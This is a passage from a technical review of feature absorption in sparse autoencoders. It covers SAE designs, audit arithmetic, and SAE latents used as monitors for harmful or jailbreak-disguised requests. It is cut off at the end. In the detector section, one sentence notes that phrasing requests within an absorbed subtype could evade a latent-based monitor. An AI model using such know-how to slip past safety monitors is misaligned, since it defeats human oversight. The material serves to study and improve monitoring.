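With the same weights, the best amount of absorption under an L1 penalty is $\lambda(1+\beta)/(2\beta)$, up to a maximum of 1. For a child present on a fifth of its parent's inputs and $\lambda = 0.1$, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Weight of the inner level, $\beta$ | Child mixed into the parent's latent, $\eta^*$ | Absorption, $\delta^*$ |
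|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka SAE) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| very large | 0.20 | 0.05 |

No weight reduces both to zero. In the standard Matryoshka SAE, the reconstruction of a text about Japan would contain a little of the India direction.

Hedging and absorption change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues try to make the two errors cancel by giving each level its own weight, a design they call a balance Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model, the parent appeared on 25% of inputs, each of three children appeared on 15% of the parent's inputs, and the inner level had a single latent. A weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. The researchers started training at the correct solution, so a well-chosen weight can keep the SAE near the true features, but the experiment doesn't test whether training would find them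 from a random start.

The cancellation also depends on how common the child is. When the three children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best single weight, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. The formulas give the same pattern, because $\eta^*$ rises with $q$ (from 0.003 to 0.13 here) and $\delta^*$ doesn't depend on $q$. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

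They then trained balance Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 latents, five levels and a budget of 40, using ten random seeds for each setting. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next level's, so a multiple of 0 gives an ordinary SAE and a multiple of 1 a standard Matryoshka SAE. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than both on feature splitting, sparse probing and a test of whether ablating one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected, and it still scored well on absorption. Scores on a related test, which removes an unwanted association such as gender from a classifier of professions, were better at higher multiples. The researchers cannot fully explain why the two tests gave different results, since they measure much the same thing.

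*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats Matryoshka training as a partial fix and proposes a distillation method to reduce the remaining redundancy.

### Tree SAE

A Matryoshka SAE has levels, but it doesn't assign a particular parent to each child. *Tree SAE* does. Each latent in its upper levels belongs to one parent in a lower level or to an imaginary root, and it can fire only when its parent fires:

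$$h_c^* = h_c \cdot \mathbf{1}(h_p^* > 0)$$

Here $h_c$ is the child latent's ordinary activation and $h_p^*$ is its parent's activation after the same rule. The rule makes full absorption between a latent and its assigned parent impossible. If Asia is the parent of India, for example, the India latent cannot fire while the Asia latent is at zero. But if training attaches the India latent to the root or to a different parent, it can still absorb the Asia feature. Partial absorption also remains possible, because the child can fire even when its parent's activation is only 0.01.

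The loss adds up the reconstruction errors level by level, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so a weak parent raises the loss. Training also periodically reassigns dead latents, which no longer fire on any input, to parents with a large accumulated loss. In one SAE, this step reduced the share of dead latents in the third level from 8% to almost none. Halfway through training, any latents that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire freely.

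The paper uses two conditions to decide whether a pair of latents is really a parent and child. The first, activation coverage, requires that the parent fires on nearly all of the child's inputs. This is too weak alone, because very broad latents pass it for unrelated children, as noted earlier. The second, the reconstruction condition, requires that both decoder directions help to reconstruct the child's concept:

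$$S_{\text{res}} = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the two decoder directions and $d_c^*$ is the direction of a probe trained to recognise the child latent's inputs.

Both conditions can hold for a pair with partial absorption. If $d_c^*$ is $f_1 + f_2$ scaled to length 1, then with separate latents both decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. With full absorption, the child's cosine rises to 1 but the parent's stays at 0.71, so the score doesn't change. Coverage detects full absorption because the two latents never fire together, but under partial absorption the parent still fires. The conditions are better at rejecting unrelated pairs, which is why the paper introduces them.

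*Tree SAE* also gives a proof that its loss and firing rule together lead either to a high reconstruction score or to a parent that learns the child's concept directly. The proof covers only inputs that contain the child, so it leaves out the other inputs on which the parent's latent should fire, and those inputs determine whether the latent means "Asia".

The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had about the same amount of absorption and splitting, and both had less than TopK SAEs. At 6,144 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either other design. The paper gives a high number of dead latents as the main drawback of the rigid structure, and some assigned pairs still failed the reconstruction condition.

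### Older penalties and two-level dictionaries

Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2011) put a tree into sparse coding long before researchers used SAEs on language models. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, they arrange the dictionary entries in a tree chosen in advance and form a group from each entry and all its descendants. The penalty adds up the lengths of the groups' activation vectors. For one parent and one child with equal weights, it is

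$$\Omega(h) = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2} + h_2$$

The child's activation counts in both groups. Once the child is active, the penalty also has no slope at $h_1 = 0$, so it never pushes the parent exactly to zero. With length-1 decoder directions, an input containing both features has these penalties:

| Absorption, $\delta$ | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 0.32 | 1.73 | 2.30 |
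| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The tree penalty is highest at full absorption, which reverses the L1 ranking. But its minimum in this example is near $\delta = 0.32$, so it would still favour partial absorption. It also requires choosing the tree beforehand. Tree SAE's firing rule turns the same preference into a strict rule, and its reassignment step learns the tree during training.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) proposes a dictionary with top-level and low-level latents. It adds a penalty that pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others, in order to avoid redundant latents such as several for "dog". This penalty cannot detect absorption between two top-level latents. In the proof's family of SAEs,

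$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

and the other product, $f_2 \cdot f_1$, is also zero. The penalty is the same at every $\delta$, so any protection against absorption has to come from the separation into two levels.

### Penalties on similar decoder directions

Absorption adds part of the parent's direction to the child's decoder direction, which makes the two more alike. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty on similar decoder directions to a BatchTopK SAE. The penalty is calculated by squaring each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, then averaging over latents. Comparing all pairs would be too slow, so the method randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 at each step and compares only within groups.

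One experiment used SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in traditional SAEs. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in BatchTopK SAEs and 1.5 times lower than in Matryoshka SAEs. The SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs and about 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs. The language model's predictions were nearly the same with these reconstructions as with those from BatchTopK SAEs.

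The size of this reduction is a little surprising, because the penalty should act weakly on the most familiar cases. When parent and child are equally strong, full absorption gives their decoder directions a cosine of 0.71, which is 0.50 when squared. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, which is 0.014 when squared, about 35 times smaller. Its nearest neighbour in the dictionary is also more likely to be a latent for a similar word than to be the S latent, in which case the penalty would not act on the S component at all.

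The penalty doesn't depend on how often the latents fire, whereas absorption reduces the loss in proportion to how often the child occurs. The penalty should therefore prevent absorption by rare children better than by common ones, which should help a "starts with S" parent because most words that start with S are rare.

Decoder directions can also be orthogonal but wrong, as in the toy model from *Broken Latents* with five latents and 20 features. If the model's directions for Asia and India overlap, an orthogonality penalty would push correct latents away from those directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies a similar penalty to every pair of decoder directions in a TopK SAE, to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others.

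Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that the underlying problem is that L1 and TopK judge each input separately. An SAE can therefore represent the same concept with different latents on different inputs at no cost. Their penalty covers a whole batch. For a pair of latents, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds the two roots. In the two-feature case,

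$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{A + (1-\delta)^2 B} + \sqrt{\delta^2 B + C}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the parent's summed squared strengths on inputs without and with the child, and $C$ is the child's own summed squared strength. Spreading a concept over two latents generally costs more than keeping it in one, because the roots of two sums add up to more than the root of their total.

Jin and colleagues show that this penalty rises with absorption once absorption is above a certain level. Below that level it falls, so the penalty has its minimum at

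$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/C}}$$

With the toy rates, a batch of 100 inputs has 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both. The penalty is 7.24 without absorption, falls to its minimum of 7.07 when absorption is one third, and rises to 7.63 with full absorption. In the researchers' SAEs with 65,536 latents, the median ratio $A/C$ was 81.56, so for a typical pair, reducing absorption to about a tenth gives the lowest penalty. The researchers' condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they tested, and the exceptions had little absorption to begin with.

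The penalty applies to each latent and its nearest neighbour, weighted by the squared cosine between them so that unrelated latents don't merge. The weighting makes the penalty weak on cases like "short", for the same reason as in *OrtSAE*. The penalty reportedly reduces both absorption and splitting while preserving reconstruction.

### Other encoders and repairs after training

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once, whereas matching pursuit, an older algorithm that Costa and colleagues adapted for SAEs in 2025, picks them one at a time. It chooses the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. The method seems well suited to hierarchies because the remainder still contains India after the encoder has picked Asia and subtracted it.

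The order of selection doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, though. The encoder needs two steps to reconstruct $f_1 + f_2$ if the dictionary has separate directions for Asia ($f_1$) and India ($f_2$). If the dictionary instead contains $f_1$ and the merged direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the merged direction matches the input better than $f_1$ does (1.41 against 1) and leaves no residual, so the encoder finishes in one step. In the experiments of *Tree SAE*, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the four designs but clearly more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs.

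*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* builds the encoder's weights from smaller factors to reduce compute, and reports less absorption for a fixed amount of compute. This is useful to someone with limited compute, but comparing SAEs at equal compute is a different test from comparing them at equal width and L0.

Researchers can also look for absorption in an SAE's decoder without changing the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) introduced the meta-SAE, a second SAE that breaks the first one's decoder directions into smaller parts. Bussmann and colleagues summarise the result as showing that latents often consist of more basic ones. An India latent that has absorbed Asia might break into a part for Asia and a part specific to India. A researcher could then treat Asia as present whenever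 the Asia latent or any latent with an Asia part fires.

A meta-SAE would work best when the parent makes up a large part of the absorbing latent. It would probably miss the small S component of the "short" latent, because it also has a sparsity limit and leaving that component out would add little to its error. So far, researchers have used meta-SAEs mainly as a test. Korznikov and colleagues use one to measure how often latents merge independent concepts, and find 15% less merging in their SAE design than in traditional SAEs.

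### Results side by side

The table collects the comparisons that hold the language model and the width fixed.

| Design | Language model and width | L0 | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 40 | 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK | 70% of variance, against 72% for BatchTopK |
| OrtSAE | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 70 | 65% lower than traditional SAEs | slightly below BatchTopK, about 2% above Matryoshka |
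| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small, 24,576 | 32 to 80 | lower than TopK, similar to Matryoshka | better than TopK and Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 small, 24,576 | varies by input | higher than TopK | best of the four designs tested |

The first two rows share a layer, a width and a number of training tokens, so they are close to a direct comparison, but the SAEs were trained on different text and have different L0 values. A 90% reduction at an L0 of 40 and a 65% reduction at an L0 of 70 therefore don't show that Matryoshka training works better. Korznikov and colleagues describe the two designs as similar on absorption. The GPT-2 rows come from a single paper that proposes one of the designs, and the matching pursuit SAEs determined their own sparsity, so their L0 didn't exactly match the others'.

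### Does a lower score mean a recovered hierarchy?

Nearly all these scores come from first-letter spelling, which covers only 26 parent features. A method that prevents absorption in the letter latents will score well even if absorption persists in the thousands of other hierarchies in the dictionary.

Even for a single parent, hedging can lower the absorption score without producing a clean latent. For example, in a Matryoshka SAE with a very heavily weighted inner level, the Asia latent fires on every text about Asia, so its absorption is close to zero, but its decoder direction contains 0.20 of India. Experiments with balance Matryoshka SAEs also suggest this, since some tests other than absorption gave their best results at a setting between the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE.

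The absorption rate can also fall while the main latent keeps missing tokens. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that, across whole SAEs, the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the share of a letter's tokens that the main latent missed, but 0.95 with the share it missed while another latent associated with the letter fired. The absorption rate therefore tracks this second kind of miss, and a design that stopped the other latents from firing on those tokens would lower it without recovering any of the tokens.

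It is also unclear whether spelling absorption always involves a parent and a child. If "contains st" and "starts with S" merely overlap, a method that makes both latents fire on "stasis" handles the overlap correctly but doesn't recover a hierarchy.

SAE designs rank differently on direct tests of hierarchy than on absorption scores. *Tree SAE* took 100 likely parent latents from each SAE and searched for their children. A pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five most similar to the probe direction for the child. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than Matryoshka SAEs, even when the researchers used co-activation to find children in both, although the two designs had similar absorption. The test uses the condition that Tree SAEs are built to satisfy, so it probably favours them. According to the same paper, matching pursuit SAEs had recovered a toy hierarchy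 that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct, but they did worse than TopK SAEs on spelling.

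## Missed cases when a latent is used as a concept detector

If an SAE latent tracked a concept exactly, it could detect that concept without anyone collecting labelled examples to train a classifier. For example, a company could flag every conversation in which a "bioweapons" latent fires. Absorption undermines this use because the latent can fail to fire on whole kinds of examples, even when the usual checks show no problem.

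### Why the misses are silent

People usually decide what a latent means by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. If a latent means "Asia except India", those texts are all about Asia, so most readers would label it "Asia". Its precision under that label is perfect, because it never fires on texts about places outside Asia. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem either, since the SAE reconstructs texts about India equally well at every level of absorption.

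Reviewers can't tell from the latent's value that it has missed a text. An ordinary classifier often scores a missed text just below its cutoff, so reviewers can find such texts by reading borderline cases or lowering the cutoff. In the two-feature proof, the Asia latent's value before the ReLU on a text about India is $1 - \delta$.

| Text about | No absorption ($\delta = 0$) | Partial absorption ($\delta = 0.5$) | Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
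|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under full absorption, a text about India has the same value as a text about France, so any cutoff low enough to flag India also flags every text that has nothing to do with Asia. An encoder bias doesn't change this, because it shifts all the values by the same amount. A text about India can even have a lower value than one about France. For example, if it contains the Asia feature at strength 0.8, full absorption gives it a value of −0.2.

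Lowering the cutoff can help under partial absorption, as the $\delta = 0.5$ column shows. In a TopK SAE, reading values from before the TopK step could also recover some misses, since the parent's value before that step was usually positive in the test described earlier.

### How many examples an audit needs

The arithmetic in this part is this reference's own. Suppose a reviewer randomly samples $n$ texts that are about the concept and checks whether the latent fires on each. If absorption stops the latent from firing on a share $q$ of all such texts, the sample contains no misses with probability $(1-q)^n$.

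| Share of positives absorbed | Chance that 50 random positives show no miss | Positives needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 598 |

Fifty examples are usually enough to show that a latent misses one case in twenty, but usually too few to show that it misses one in two hundred.

Finding the positives is harder than checking them. The reviewer can't collect them only from texts on which the latent fires, since that would leave out every miss. Searching the texts on which it doesn't fire is slow because misses are rare. If 1% of all texts are about the concept and absorption makes the latent miss 5% of those, only about one in 2,000 of the texts on which it doesn't fire is a miss.

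Overall recall on a random sample also hides where the misses are concentrated. If India accounts for 5% of the texts about Asia and the India latent has absorbed all of them, the Asia latent's recall is 95% overall, but zero on India and 100% on every other country. In a collection where 40% of the texts about Asia are about India, the same latent's recall would be 60%. Someone trying to evade a monitor could lower recall further by using only phrasings that fall in an absorbed subtype, since the latent misses all of them.

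Sampling by subtype finds such gaps with fewer texts. With 20 equally common subtypes, one text from each is enough to reveal a fully absorbed subtype, while random sampling needs 59 texts for a 95% chance of including it. But this works only if the reviewer's list includes the absorbed subtype. Countries are easy to list, but few people testing a latent for words starting with S would think to check "short" separately.

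### Precision and recall on first letters

First letters are the only concept for which researchers have both compared single latents with probes across a large collection of SAEs and measured absorption. The letter latents did not match the probes in any Gemma Scope SAE. *A is for Absorption* found that the latents had high precision and low recall in sparse (low-L0) SAEs, and the reverse in dense ones.

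The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. But the best L0 differed between letters. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 in the sparsest SAEs, while others did best at an L0 of about 30 to 50. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages. Finding the best SAE for each concept would require scoring many SAEs on labelled examples of that concept, which removes much of the convenience of using a latent.

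Absorption would produce the high precision and low recall found in sparse SAEs, but so would a threshold set too high. The confirmed cases of absorption seem too few to explain the whole gap. In Dvořák's replication, the mean absorption rate at layer 12 was 0.032. For a latent with precision and recall of 0.81, raising recall by 0.032 would lift F1 only from 0.81 to about 0.83. The strict test misses partial and shared absorption, so the true contribution is probably larger, but nobody has measured how much of the gap would close if every absorbed case were recovered.

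### Telling absorption apart from other causes

A latent can miss a concept for several reasons, and each leaves different evidence. The table applies when there is a labelled example that the latent has missed.

| Cause | Probe on the model's activation | Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Other latents on this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | finds the concept | finds it | supply the concept's direction |
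| The SAE has no latent for the concept | finds it | misses it | don't supply it |
| The latent's threshold is too high | finds it | misses it | don't supply it |
| The latent mixes the concept with a frequent companion | finds it | usually finds it | correct some of the mixture |
| The latent always meant something narrower | finds it | finds it | supply the concept's direction |
| The model doesn't represent the concept | misses it | misses it | don't supply it |

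When a latent doesn't fire on an input that contains its concept, the most useful check is to run a probe for the concept on both the original activation and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Absorption moves the parent's direction to a different latent but leaves it in $\hat{x}$, so a probe that works on the activation but fails on the reconstruction is evidence of some other problem. Success on both is consistent with absorption but doesn't establish it, because a label that is too broad would give the same result on any one input. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher has to look at which other inputs the latent fires on. If a latent labelled "Asia" fires on texts about every Asian country except India, it has a gap that absorption could explain, but if it fires only on texts about Japan and Korea, the label was probably too broad.

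A badly chosen L0 acts through the causes in the other rows, so it has no row of its own. A very low L0 increases absorption and makes the SAE drop weak features.

### Tests on practical concepts

Researchers have tested SAE latents as detectors for concepts more useful than spelling. Most of these tests report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

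The AUC can stay high even when a latent fails to fire on some positives. Suppose a latent never fires on a negative and is zero on a share $m$ of the positives. Those positives tie with the negatives, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is $1 - m/2$. A latent that misses 5% of positives has an AUC of 0.975, and one with an AUC of 0.99 may be missing 2%.

**Bioweapons prompts.** In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) compared how well classifiers trained on SAE latents and classifiers trained on raw activations could tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a million-latent SAE for Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. They describe the work as preliminary.

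Classifiers using latents and those using raw activations performed similarly. The latents did as well or slightly better on synthetic prompts when the researchers used each latent's highest activation over the whole prompt. Raw activations did slightly better for Sonnet on the "human" dataset. The latents had their largest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

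This result doesn't show that a single latent is a reliable detector, because the classifiers could use as many latents as they needed. If the latent for dangerous pathogens missed some cases because of absorption, the classifier could catch them by also giving weight to the latents for particular pathogens. Decision trees, which use only a few latents, did worse than the full classifiers. But trees on raw activations did worse than trees on latents, so the drop was probably due in part to the trees themselves.

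Where the latents did worse, adding the SAE's reconstruction error to the classifier eliminated the difference. This suggests that absorption wasn't the cause, since absorption doesn't add anything to the reconstruction error. The evidence is weak, though, because the reconstruction error alone worked about as well as either alternative. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty shrinks every latent's activation, which leaves part of each one in the error.

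In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test in which detectors had to recognise requests for harmful help, even when disguised by a jailbreak. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. Some harmless examples paired harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as a request to put the text in capital letters, so detectors couldn't classify every example correctly by matching alarming words alone.

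A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on familiar examples, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

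Smith and colleagues name absorption as a general flaw of SAEs but don't attribute these misses to it, and one of their checks suggests that something else contributed. On unfamiliar data, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUC 0.048 lower than the raw probe with the original SAE, and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. On familiar data, the difference was below 0.003. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information that generalises, which absorption alone would not cause.

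The failure of the single latent is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect a mixture:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
2. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
3. The dictionary may lack some of the directions.
4. It may contain latents for misleading patterns in the training data that are as easy to use as the right ones.

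Absorption would be one version of the second explanation. The misses would occur if a general "harmful request" latent did not activate on, say, requests about weapons. They would also occur if the dictionary never had a general latent, only separate ones for weapons, drugs and fraud. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to calculate whether other latents supplied the probe direction on the missed prompts, as SAEBench does for first letters.

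In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained probes on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, choosing the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five baseline methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

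Adding SAE probes to the five baselines did not help when the best method for each task was picked on validation data. An SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding the probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

The measured advantage of SAE probes depends on the baseline. On 60 tasks, they beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when both read only the last token of the prompt. This rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also learn which tokens to read.

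Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test their misses for absorption, but some of their results bear on it. Probes did better with denser SAEs, as we would expect if absorption were hurting them, although denser SAEs also lose less information. SAE width made little difference, whereas absorption increases with width. The clearest evidence is a comparison of eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, including the Matryoshka SAE, which removes most absorption. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If absorption were the main thing holding back SAE probes, the Matryoshka SAE should have done clearly better than the others.

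That inference is limited because the comparison used probes with 16 latents, which can compensate for some absorption by including the child's latents, and SAEs with 16,000 latents, which have less absorption to remove. The comparison suggests that absorption isn't the main problem for a probe that reads many latents, but it provides little evidence about whether the same is true for a person watching a single latent.

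In one task, the researchers found a latent that detects whether a sentence mentions a living room, with an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They also translated the phrase "living room" into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English phrase and did not fire at all on the French one.

Someone who had read only the latent's English examples would have labelled it "mentions of living rooms" and expected it to work in French. The failure in French could be absorption, if a latent for French household words supplies the living-room direction. The latent could equally detect only the English phrase and have been labelled too broadly, which is Kantamneni and colleagues' explanation. It would help to check whether the latents that fire on the French phrase write part of the English latent's decoder direction, although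 a shared direction could also mean that the SAE had split the concept by language.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a stricter control. On sentiment, news topics and emotions, it compares probes using 1, 20 and 100 latents with probes on the full activation, on the single direction along which activations vary most, and on 20 active latents chosen at random. The random latents matter because a probe's accuracy on well-chosen latents is weak evidence of what they mean if random ones do nearly as well. The score is accuracy, which combines misses with false alarms, so it can't reveal absorption either.

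| Test | What the detector could read | Traced to absorption? | What else could explain the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, bioweapons | all latents | no | information lost in the reconstruction; misleading patterns in the synthetic prompts |
| Smith and colleagues, harmful intent | 1 to 50 latents | no | information lost in the reconstruction; no general latent for harmful intent |
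| Kantamneni and colleagues, 113 tasks | mostly 16 or 128 latents | no | low L0; labels that were too broad |

Sam Marks, who co-wrote an earlier paper on circuits made of SAE latents, objected to treating such tests as evidence about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, its sparse probes might generalise no better than ordinary ones. The tests would then show only that classifiers don't benefit from relying on a few understandable concepts.

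A member of the DeepMind team replied that the tests were one of several reasons for their pessimism, along with known flaws such as absorption, missing features and latents that often fail to fire. They also thought a large gap between SAEs and probes still counted against SAEs, since it implied that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. The objection seems right about probes with many latents, but it is weaker against the single-latent results, because a person who monitors one latent depends on that latent firing whenever the concept is present.

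### Is the information still in the other latents?

A defender of SAEs could reply that absorption loses nothing. The SAE still writes the Asia direction on texts about India, so anyone who reads all the latents can recover it. In the two-feature proof this is exactly true. Giving the Asia latent a weight of 1 and the India latent a weight of $\delta$ produces

$$1 \cdot (1 - \delta) + \delta \cdot 1 = 1$$

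on a text about India, the same as on a text about Japan. The results of Bricken and colleagues are consistent with this, since their classifiers on all latents did about as well as classifiers on raw activations.

But someone who knows only that one latent is labelled "Asia" doesn't know which other latents to add or what weights to give them. Training a classifier to find the weights requires labelled examples of Asia, and someone who has those could train a probe on the raw activations instead, without an SAE. The reply therefore supports SAEs as a way of storing information but not as a source of detectors that need no labels.

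The reply also assumes that the reconstruction is good. The result for harmful intent suggests that a reconstruction can be good enough on familiar text but lose something important on new text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study of 113 datasets, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

### Remedies for someone who needs a detector

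Someone who can't retrain the SAE has three main options.

The simplest way to recover the missed texts is to group latents, flagging a text if the Asia latent or any of its children fires. If the hierarchy has no exceptions, this works without lowering precision, because every text about India is also about Asia. If a supposed child also fires outside the parent concept, precision can drop sharply. For example, grouping the S latent with latent 2108, the "st" latent described earlier, would recover 306 missed tokens but add about 1,900 false positives.

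The user also has to find the children. One way is to list the latents whose decoder directions have a positive cosine with the main latent's, then check the texts on which they fire. The list would be long, because even if the decoder directions were random in Gemma 2 2B's activation space, about 130 of 16,000 latents would have a cosine above 0.05 with the main latent. Raising the cutoff would shorten the list but also exclude many real absorbing latents.

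A variant avoids the list by adding up every latent's contribution along the main latent's decoder direction $d_1$:

$$s = \sum_i h_i \, (d_i \cdot d_1)$$

In the two-feature proof, the sum $s$ is 1 on texts about Japan and India and 0 on texts about France, whatever the value of $\delta$. The sum doesn't use the Asia latent's encoder direction, which absorption corrupts, and it requires no labels.

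The weakness of this sum is interference from other features. If 60 unrelated features are present at the same strength as Asia, their random overlaps with $d_1$ in Gemma 2 2B would add noise to $s$ with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and a cutoff of 0.5 would still work reasonably well. If they are five times as strong as Asia, as the "short" latent was relative to the S latent, the noise would rise to about 0.8 and no cutoff would separate the cases. Hedging would also put part of a child feature into $d_1$ itself. There seems to be no published test of this sum as a detector.

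With labelled data, a $k$-sparse probe works well when a few child latents account for most of the misses, as the India latent did in the earlier F1 example, but poorly when many children each account for a small share. Adding a child responsible for 0.5% of the positives would raise F1 by about 0.0025, which is hard to distinguish from test-set noise.

A sparse probe also can't correct for the absorption of a subtype that is missing from its training data. If no training example is about India, nothing in training pushes the probe to give the India latent any weight, and it will miss texts about India later. This may partly explain why the sparse probes for harmful intent did well on familiar jailbreaks and worse on new ones, although misleading patterns in the training data would have the same effect.

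**A probe on raw activations.** Absorption can't affect a probe that doesn't use the SAE, and a probe of this kind was the strongest detector in the harmful intent test. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did and think such probes could already monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute. They also mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

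*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that raw probes did substantially worse when they averaged normalised activations over a whole passage than when they read the last token. The type of regularisation made no visible difference.

The labels need the most care. A probe trained on examples collected with an SAE latent can learn to miss the same cases as the latent. For example, an Asia latent that misses India labels texts about India as negative. In the two-feature proof, a flat boundary can separate Asia without India from everything else, so a linear probe can learn the exception perfectly. In practice, regularisation might smooth over small exceptions, but it is safer to have a person or another model label the examples by their meaning. An SAE can still help clean the data. Smith and colleagues used one to notice that all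 the questions in an early version of their dataset were harmless, so a detector could have learned to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could reveal similar flaws.

Sparse probes and raw probes both need labelled examples, but SAEs are most attractive when there are none. Marks thinks that most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing a model's reasoning where no data isolates the part of interest, such as when distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks a person believes. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating the data as into interpretability.

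If Marks is right, absorption is most serious in these cases, because without labels nobody can measure the latent's recall, train a probe to replace it or confirm that another latent has taken over the concept. A person could still treat the latent's firing as evidence that the concept is present, since absorption doesn't reduce precision, but couldn't conclude that the concept is absent when the latent doesn't fire.

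### What absorption costs circuit analysis

A circuit is a set of components in a model, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Researchers who use latents as the components hope that a few will be enough to explain a behaviour. *A is for Absorption* warns that they may need many more than expected.

The ideal circuit for naming first letters would have 26 letter latents. With about 79 absorbing latents per letter, as in the wide TopK SAE mentioned earlier, a complete circuit could need roughly 2,000 more, most of which would matter for only a few words. If the method keeps only latents whose average effect over many prompts passes a cutoff, it would probably discard these latents, and the circuit would look simple and explain most of the behaviour. The remaining failures would look like noise, but each is a word on which the model uses the same letter direction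 and the SAE represents it with another latent.

On a single prompt, absorption has the opposite effect and makes the circuit look simpler than it should. The circuit for a text about India has one latent instead of separate latents for Asia and India, so the India latent would appear to influence an answer about continents directly. A person might conclude that the model has memorised a fact about India, when it actually uses a general Asia feature that it also uses for Japan.

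Absorption can also create a connection that the model doesn't have. To find out what turns a latent on, researchers can multiply the vector that an earlier component writes by the latent's encoder direction. For an earlier component that writes only the India feature, the effect on the absorbed Asia latent is

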